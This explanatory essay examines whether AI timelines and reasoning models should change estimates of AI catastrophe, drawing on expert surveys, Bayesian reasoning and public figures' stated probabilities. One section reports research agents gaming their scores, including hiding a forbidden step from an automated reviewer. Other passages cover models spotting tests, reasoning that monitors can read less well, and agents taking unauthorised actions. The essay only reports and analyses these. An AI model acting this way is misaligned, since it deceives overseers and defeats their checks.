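If advanced AI arrives later, the political setting could be worse. According to Forethought's note, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead in AI by 2045, and extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. The world would also spend more years with AI that could help someone design a pandemic but could not yet help prevent one. War between great powers might be especially likely in this period.

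Two contributors to the note, identified as Mia and Will, gave rough estimates of these dangers for futures in which AI itself does not take over. They estimated the chance that the world avoids having fewer than 20 people control nearly all its resources, and then the chance that it avoids other catastrophes, such as wars and engineered pandemics, over about the next century. Multiplying the two chances and subtracting the result from 100% gives the probability of at least one such disaster.

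| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26% | 21% |
| 2035 | 23% | 16% |
| 2045 | 29% | 24% |

Both contributors rate 2035 as the safest year for advanced AI to arrive. Mia estimates that, if the United States dominates, the risk of a coup there falls from 22% for arrival in 2027 to 7% for arrival in 2045. Between the same years, her estimate of the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every other country rises from 10% to 50%. The contributors describe many of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and say that they might have ranked the years differently on another day. This caveat matters because the differences behind the ranking are small.

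The note is clearer about AI takeover itself, concluding that the risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. The shape of a person's curve may therefore depend on what they count as doom. If they count only AI takeover, later arrival probably lowers the risk throughout the period. If they also count permanent rule by a few people, the risk could fall for some years and then rise again. This may be one reason a minority of respondents in Lifland's thread considered late AGI more dangerous.

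The note mainly advises people where to direct their effort. It recommends that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately focus on the possibility of an early arrival, when few others would have time to help. It advises donors to think more about dates near 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. The contributors expect a future without AI takeover to be worth 30–50% more if the transition comes in 2035 than in 2027, so lowering the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would be as valuable as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The priorities of people who follow this advice are poor evidence of their p(doom), because someone could spend every working day preparing for AGI in 2027 while thinking that date unlikely.

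### When two beliefs travel together

Kokotajlo's comment was a reply to Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), which discusses a survey of climate experts. The experts who expected the worst damage and had the least faith in current efforts to cut emissions were also more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Heninger would have expected them to be more open to it. He guessed that each expert had an overall feeling about how bad climate change is, a "general factor of doom", and based their answers to every specific question on that feeling.

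Heninger wondered whether people who work on AI safety do the same. He listed nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI good values, and how hard it is to govern AI research. Some pairs of answers should be related, but it would be surprising if a person who was pessimistic about one question were pessimistic about all nine. He had the impression that many people's answers did follow this pattern, though he admitted he had no good evidence.

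Heninger had little evidence, and it was mixed. One graph seemed to show some correlation between two questions about doom, but according to its own description it was badly out of date and full of errors. He also looked at a few pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom don't work on safety. In one pair, the probability that humanity loses control of human-level AI and goes extinct did not look correlated with the probability that such AI arrives within ten years. This was only a spot check, and he wasn't sure whether the respondents had detailed models of the future or no model at all, but it didn't show the heavy correlation that Kokotajlo thought was justified.

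Another reader suggested that several gloomy views may come from thinking of AGI as a state into which current research will fall by default, with little warning. That belief leads to short timelines, a fast takeoff and doubts about solving alignment in time, so a person who holds all three isn't necessarily just expressing a mood. Many of the same people also believed that a frightening accident would change nobody's behaviour, and that someone would pour resources into AGI despite serious efforts to stop them. The reader couldn't see why thinking of AGI this way should make people certain of those things too. Kokotajlo agreed that such beliefs should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and that somebody should test how strong the connection is in practice.

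Two beliefs can go together because one supports the other, because both follow from a third, or because people pick both up from the same group. The last possibility matters a great deal for p(doom). Suppose the 50 members of a forum all expect AGI by 2030 and put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, while 50 people who have never visited it expect AGI in 2060 and put the risk at 5%. The people who expect AGI sooner also give the higher risk estimates, even though all 100 may think the date has no effect on the risk. In that case, if the outsiders come to expect AGI by 2030 because of reasoning models, their risk estimates should stay at 5%.

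So even a strong correlation across people wouldn't show how one person's risk estimate changes when their timeline does. Lifland's poll is better evidence because each person answered for several dates. But a respondent who finds both early AGI and catastrophe frightening might still pair them without having thought about why.

### What experts say about rapid progress

The largest recent survey to ask such a question is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions).

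Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of how likely an AI-related catastrophe is under different assumptions about progress. The estimates come from the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A catastrophe meant the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. This is far less than extinction, so the estimates aren't p(doom)s in the usual sense. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

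| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first. The median expert thought AI accounted for about two thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this size in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

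The large ratio for 2030 is unsurprising, since AI that is still an assistant has little opportunity to kill 800 million people. The ratio for 2100 is harder to explain. If the scenarios differed only in when very powerful AI arrived, the slow scenario would have decades to catch up, and the two probabilities should be closer together at later deadlines. They would be nearly equal by 2100 if catastrophe usually came soon after arrival.

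If powerful AI brings the same small risk every year once it exists, and it exists from 2030 in the rapid scenario, that world will have faced the risk for 70 years by 2100. For the slow world to have a fifth of the risk, it must have faced the risk for only about 14 years, which means powerful AI would have to arrive there around 2086. The same calculation for 2050 gives an arrival around 2046. No single date fits both answers, so under these assumptions timing alone can't explain the panel's median.

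The experts may doubt that powerful AI ever arrives in the slow scenario. If they thought it equally dangerous whenever it came, with a 10% risk by 2100, their 2% estimate for the slow scenario would imply only a 20% chance that it arrives this century. If they instead thought it had an 80% chance of arriving, the risk if it did arrive would be 2.5%, a quarter of the risk in the rapid scenario, which would strongly support the view that later is safer. The published medians are compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

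Rapid progress is also different from an early date. The scenarios describe only what AI can do in 2030, so AGI could still arrive in 2033 in the slow world. If AI surpasses the best humans within four years of the survey, it has also turned out to be easy to improve, which suggests a faster takeoff and more powerful systems later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the next survey's forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year jump in life expectancy, which shows how different that world is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an earlier survey that asked separately when the rapid scenario would come about, so the institute also treats the scenario and its date as different questions.

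The slow scenario is not especially slow either. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even this scenario assumes contested achievements. Part of the description is compatible with a general household robot, which Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until mid-2032. The panel's figures for the slow scenario may therefore be too high for someone who thinks progress is about to stall.

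People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. Respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that no validated method supports any of these estimates, although one of its writers advises the panel and thinks highly of it. The comparison between scenarios is more reliable than the figures, because the experts answered in the same format both times. But medians of 1%, 5% and 10% look like round numbers chosen by feel, and a constant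 ratio of five could partly reflect a general sense that one world is scarier than the other.

Superforecasters in this survey gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public, although superforecasters are often less worried about AI than experts. Disagreement about the largest catastrophes can be far wider than the gap between scenarios. In an earlier project with 22 participants, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

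The panel's experts also gave estimates without assuming any scenario. Their figures, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Giving the rapid scenario about a quarter of the weight and the slow one the rest would produce both figures. This is only a rough guide, since progress could also fall between the two scenarios and medians from many people needn't combine like one person's beliefs. If new AI systems convinced an expert with exactly these views that progress would be rapid, the expert's estimate for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%.

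## Did reasoning models and agents give reasons to judge AI more dangerous at any date?

Reasoning models and agents gave some reasons to judge AI more dangerous and some to judge it less dangerous, and how much these should change a person's estimate depends heavily on what that person already expected. Ben's 20% estimate assumes that AGI arrives, so he can ignore the dates and consider only what o1 and its successors revealed about AI itself. Some of the findings since 2024 sound alarming but would probably have appeared whether or not AI turns out well, so they give him little reason to change his estimate.

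### How far should one finding move an estimate?

Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a new finding comes in,

new odds = old odds × *L*

where *L*, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the finding if AI will end in catastrophe, divided by its probability if AI won't.

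Ben thinks that 200 of 1,000 possible futures in which somebody builds AGI end in catastrophe. He then reads that a new model cheats on its tests, and he thinks he would have read this in 60% of the bad futures and 40% of the good ones. That leaves 120 bad futures and 320 good ones, so his estimate rises from 20% to 120 out of 440, or 27%. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. If he had instead read about a successful safety method, which he would expect in 40% of the bad futures and 50% of the good ones, the ratio would be 0.8 and his estimate would fall to 80 out of 480, or 17%.

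A single finding therefore changes an estimate much only if it is considerably more likely in one kind of future than in the other. Ben would need a ratio of about 2.7 to go from 20% to 40%. For someone who starts at 1%, a ratio of 1.5 only takes the estimate to 1.5%. However impressive a new model is, its capabilities raise the estimate only if they were more likely in futures that end badly.

Anyone who would become more worried on seeing a finding must also become less worried if it fails to appear. Ben thought there was a 44% chance he would read about the cheating, and if he didn't, his estimate should have dropped to about 14%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to the 20% he started with. Someone who was nearly certain in 2023 that models would cheat had already mostly accounted for the news in their estimate.

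Ben can multiply the ratios of several findings only if each adds information the others don't. Ten reports of cheating by models trained in the same way give him little more evidence than one report would.

### Agents that exploit the rules

If the program that checks a reasoning model's answers during training has a flaw, the model can earn the same reward by exploiting the flaw as by solving the problem, and training makes both more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is an old worry about AI, but models that only predict text have few opportunities for it, while reasoning models have many because their developers run huge numbers of automatically scored attempts.

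*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports some of this behaviour in agents whose job was to make other models safer. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and received a score for each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve it.

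The concealment is the most worrying of these, since it involves misleading the reviewer as well as chasing a score. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. But the agents were under strong pressure to raise a score, and it doesn't follow that the model has aims of its own outside such tasks. I would expect some cheating of this kind in most futures, good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is probably only slightly above one.

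Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This needn't be a sign of bad intentions, but it makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Suppose a model passes a safety test in 95% of the futures that turn out well and 50% of those that end badly. A pass would lower Ben's estimate from 20% to about 12%. If models in the bad futures have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, they might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would then lower his estimate only to about 19%.

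In mid-2026, agents at AI laboratories took actions that nobody had authorised. How much this should raise risk estimates depends on why they did it. If an agent oversteps its limits to finish a task, developers can't yet rely on those limits, and anyone who had assumed they could should become more worried. Overstepping them to gain lasting influence for itself would be far stronger evidence of danger, because most AI takeover scenarios depend on that behaviour.

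### Evidence that alignment is getting easier

The written steps of a reasoning model are its clearest safety advantage over earlier systems. An agent that is about to break a rule may write down its plan first, so a person or another model can read it and stop the agent. This works only while the text reflects what determines the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the final answer doesn't require the steps to stay faithful to the model's reasoning, or even readable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model was less informative to monitors. If Ben had lowered his estimate from 20% to 17% because he could rely on readable reasoning, and then stopped relying on it, he should return to 20%.

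Chen and colleagues report a different kind of good news, from agents assigned to work on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence), reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

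For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't do well by improving the model on only one test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

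On all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no treatment in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a safety fix can easily turn out to work only on the test used to develop it.

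The agents also did well against people. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can test many more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour for computing, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

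Most of the models the agents repaired were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In an early trial on a more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not direct evidence of the model's overall alignment. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the company benefits from the conclusion that AI can help make AI safe.

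Cheap automated research is a good reason to lower an estimate of conditional risk for someone who mainly feared that developers would never find enough time to fix familiar failures. It is a much weaker reason for someone who fears a model that hides its aims, because every measure in the experiment depends on the failure being visible. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks that people can't easily check, where mistakes may pass unnoticed. Measured failures could keep falling in many of the futures that end badly, so I would put the ratio only a little below one.

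Developers' own ratings of their models' risk deserve even less weight. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to rate it safe whether or not it is. A rating that delays a release is stronger evidence because it goes against the company's interest.

### What people in 2023 said would change their minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people in April and May 2023, well before o1, how they would respond to particular events. They asked in advance because, after the fact, people can easily find a reason why any new system confirms what they already believed. The 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics finished the project with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

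The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible indicators. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated the probability of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. The table gives group medians for some of the events. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

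| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
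| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI shows it can deceive human experts over a long period | 15% | 18% / 21.3% | 5% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
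| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

One of these events appears to have happened. The mathematics indicator covered the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In 2026 Mowshowitz reported a proof of it by Claude and Levent Alpoge, which should count if experts agree that prompts to an AI produced its key parts. But participants had judged in advance that such a proof would barely change their estimates of the danger. The sceptics' median is almost the same whether or not the event happens, and the concerned group's is slightly lower if it does.

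The other indicators are harder to settle. The first requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities in real or closely simulated conditions, so unauthorised actions by an agent aren't enough. Those actions might be relevant to the third, under which hacking and several other behaviours count as seeking power. But the third also requires a developer to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, and stopping one run of an agent might not qualify. All the events in the table have until 2030 to happen, so those that haven't happened can't be counted as a no yet.

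The METR indicator reduced expected disagreement the most, but only by about 5%. For the median pair of participants, the expected gap would shrink by roughly one percentage point from 22.7. If the abilities were found by 2030, that pair's gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more worried at all. The expected reduction comes from the more likely case, in which nobody finds the abilities by then and the concerned participant becomes slightly less worried.

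The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than the one in that pair: a yes would have raised their estimate tenfold, though only to 1%. Members of the concerned group disagreed about the same event. One would have gone from 35% to 45% because the event implied shorter timelines. Another would have become a little less worried, since evaluators good enough to find such abilities by 2030 might also help to contain them. A third expected both a better policy response and an earlier AGI, and couldn't tell which would matter more.

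People may also imagine different events when they read the same indicator. If the indicator is an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it holding out against a government, while a sceptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory. They could seem to disagree about the evidence even if they would react identically to the same incident. The researchers also asked only about each event separately, although several worrying abilities could easily arrive at once.

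Each group's most informative indicator for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's risk estimate reached 5%, the median sceptic's would rise to 1%. If three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Responding to trusted colleagues may be sensible, since they may have noticed something new. But when many members of one community raise their estimates together, some may be responding to each other.

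*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar divide in a related project that ran from 2022 to 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned their suggestions into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how the answers would affect their estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, and their most informative question involved AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly. The experts also cared about concrete harm, but gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether AI was aligned. The groups were small, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the other study. A finding such as the agents' cheating could therefore matter a good deal to an alignment researcher but hardly affect the estimate of a superforecaster who is waiting for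 real damage.

News about when advanced AI would arrive could hardly change the risk estimates of the sceptics in the 2023 project either. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was already 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, certainty that it was coming this century would raise their 0.12% risk estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Only a change in how dangerous they thought such AI was could have brought their estimate near the concerned group's.

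Some of the project's participants did change their minds. As public alarm about GPT-4 grew in the spring of 2023, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited the reaction of policymakers and the public. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. An event that makes AI look more capable can therefore also make catastrophe look less likely, if it frightens people into acting.

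### When a warning sign arrives early

In biology, people said how they would respond to an AI capability before it arrived, which is rare. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Such an epidemic would be a grave disaster but far short of doom.

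The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5%, a likelihood ratio of about five, on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments by early 2026. Several other hypothetical capabilities led to similar increases. A person who held both estimates could consistently give the virology result at most a 20% chance of arriving that soon, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

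*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. By the experts' own numbers, AI matching the top virologists this early was a good reason to multiply their risk estimate by five.

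They also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

Forecasters surveyed later in 2025 didn't seem to have made the fivefold increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists and this version of the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The respondents weren't the same group, and some may not have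 known about o3's result, so this doesn't directly test whether the experts raised their estimates as they said they would. But it suggests that people may react less to an actual test score than they expect to beforehand.

The same forecasters soon had better evidence from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 AI models, some without their usual biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, a model could do very well on a written test without making beginners better at laboratory work.

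Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected later models to be more helpful, so they didn't treat the result as permanent reassurance. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median would be 0.7%.

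## Did the scientists and executives who raised the alarm in 2023 raise their figures again?

None of the nine people in the table has clearly raised or lowered their figure. Most either repeated it or never gave a second one that answers the same question. Three have held roughly steady, and the other six can't be compared. Where someone gave no usable figure in 2023, the table uses one from before o1 came out in September 2024, if there is one.

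| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Deadline or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% for an existential catastrophe, allowing for other people's views; over 50% on his own impression (June 2024) | 10–20% (August 2026) | No deadline in 2024; usually "the coming decades" since | Held |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% that AI ends humanity (March 2024) | About 20% for annihilation (February 2025) | None stated | Held |
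| Dario Amodei | 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation (autumn 2023) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | None stated | Probably held |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% for a catastrophe (July 2023) | No new figure | Partly based on human-level AI within a decade | Not comparable |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% for an irreversibly ruined future, about 20% for extinction (April 2023) | No new figure | Within ten years of building powerful AI | Not comparable |
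| Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% (December 2023) | No new figure | None stated | Not comparable |
| Max Tegmark | No matching figure | Over 90% for loss of control (April 2025) | If companies race to AGI | Not comparable |
| Vitalik Buterin | About 10%, second-hand and undated | 12% (August 2025) | None stated | Not comparable |
| Scott Aaronson | No matching figure | 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom (October 2026) | AI need only play a causal role | Not comparable |

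The table leaves out Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who were already close to certain of catastrophe in 2023, so their estimates could hardly rise. It also leaves out two executives who signed that year's statement on extinction but avoid giving numbers. In October 2025, Sam Altman said only that the probability was big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said the risk is worth researching very carefully. Either man could have become much more worried since 2023 without a published figure showing it.

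### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best test case because interviewers have asked him for a number so often. At first he wouldn't give one. In March 2023 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between "naught percent and 100 percent" and added only that it was not inconceivable, according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

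Hinton was more worried by May. Ben Lazarus interviewed him for The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, starting ten minutes after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton said he had always more or less ignored the threat of extinction but now saw a significant chance of it. Google's language model PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny.

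When Lazarus pressed him on how likely AI was to kill billions of people, Hinton borrowed an argument from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, which he admitted he was summarizing sloppily, that anyone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%. This rule would give the same answer for any poorly understood danger, so the difference between this 50% and his 10–20% in 2026 probably doesn't reflect a large fall in his estimate.

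Hinton explained his estimate more fully in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session at METR. He thought the existential risk was above 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, his figure would be 10–20%. He could honestly hold both figures, because disagreement from several well-informed colleagues is evidence that you may be wrong. Many forecasters deliberately keep their first impression separate from the number they would bet on.

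But the blended figure is a poor way to detect a change in Hinton's own view. Suppose his impression is 50%, his colleagues average 5%, and he gives his own view a weight of 22%. The blend is about 15%. If new AI systems raised his impression to 70% while his colleagues stayed at 5%, the blend would rise to about 19%, and he could still say "10 to 20%". The weights are invented, but any similar ones would hide most of the change in his view.

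A BBC interview in December 2024, a few days after OpenAI previewed o3, gave the first indication of whether reasoning models had changed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate. The Guardian reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years from 10% to 10–20%. But when the interviewer asked whether his analysis had changed, Hinton replied "Not really", adding that if anything the number was going up. He had given the same range at METR six months earlier.

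A year later he told CNN that he had become more worried because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become notably better at reasoning and at deceiving people (Storyboard18). These abilities set the new systems apart, yet in the same interview he repeated his old estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would take over. He gave the same range to CNN in August 2026, and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

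Hinton came closest to a new estimate on BBC Newsnight on 9 September 2026. The presenter asked him about the claim that AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and he confirmed the figure when she repeated it. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be very foolish to assume 1%.

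Whether 10% within ten years is a worse forecast than 10–20% over the coming decades depends on how he spreads the risk over time. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which also quotes him calling such numbers "all just gut feelings". If the risk is the same every year, that works out at 10.6% over the first ten years. His Newsnight answer 14 months later is therefore almost the same, though "catastrophic harm" may cover more than the death of everyone. He was also agreeing to a number that the presenter had supplied, and people's estimates tend to settle near a figure given in the question.

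Hinton's timeline did shorten. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on the Newsnight interview, reports him saying that he used to think the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. He had already dropped the 30-to-50-year estimate by the time he left Google, so only the latest change could be a response to reasoning models and agents. That change should have raised any estimate of the risk within ten years, and perhaps it did, but Hinton doesn't seem to have given a ten-year figure in 2023 to compare with this one.

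He doesn't seem to have mentioned his impression of more than 50% again in his 2026 interviews. In November he said that he didn't consider himself a doomer, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report on another interview with the Guardian. He meant that he didn't necessarily expect AI to wipe out humanity, although people might turn out to have been better off without it. This is slightly at odds with a private estimate above 50% but doesn't contradict it, since someone who puts the risk at 55% also thinks survival quite possible.

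The November interview also suggests how a person could grow more alarmed without raising their risk estimate. Hinton compared that summer's incidents with AI agents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought AI's equivalent of Chernobyl might come that year or the next, perhaps as a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. He said people would recover and the world's leaders, except Donald Trump, would finally come to their senses. On this view, a bad accident is evidence of danger but is also what would be most likely to prompt a response. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a similar argument. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew. But Hinton has never given this as the reason his range has stayed the same, and the blending of other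 people's opinions explains it at least as well.

### What Yoshua Bengio's 20% was made of

Bengio, a Turing Award winner who did much of the early work on neural networks alongside Hinton, is unusual in having explained how he reached his estimate. In July 2023 he told Australia's ABC News that he got "around, like, 20 per cent" for the chance of a catastrophic outcome. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale.

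Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so he must have applied some further discount or rounded loosely. The exact discount doesn't matter for seeing what an earlier date would do. Dividing 20% by 50% gives 40%, which is the risk he implicitly assigned if human-level AI arrived within the decade. With *p* as the chance that it does,

Bengio's figure = 40% × *p*

At *p* = 75%, Bengio's estimate would be 30%, and at 95% it would be 38%. If o1 and its successors had made him nearly sure of human-level AI by 2033, and he had changed nothing else, his estimate should have almost doubled. This is the deadline effect with a real person's numbers. Because his *p* started at only 50%, the effect could raise his estimate more than it could for most people who were worried in 2023.

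Yoshua Bengio doesn't seem to have published a revised figure, and his later statements are mixed. When he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs, in June 2025, he cited signs of deception and self-preservation in the leading models. In a January 2026 interview, he said the group's research had made him much more optimistic because he was now confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

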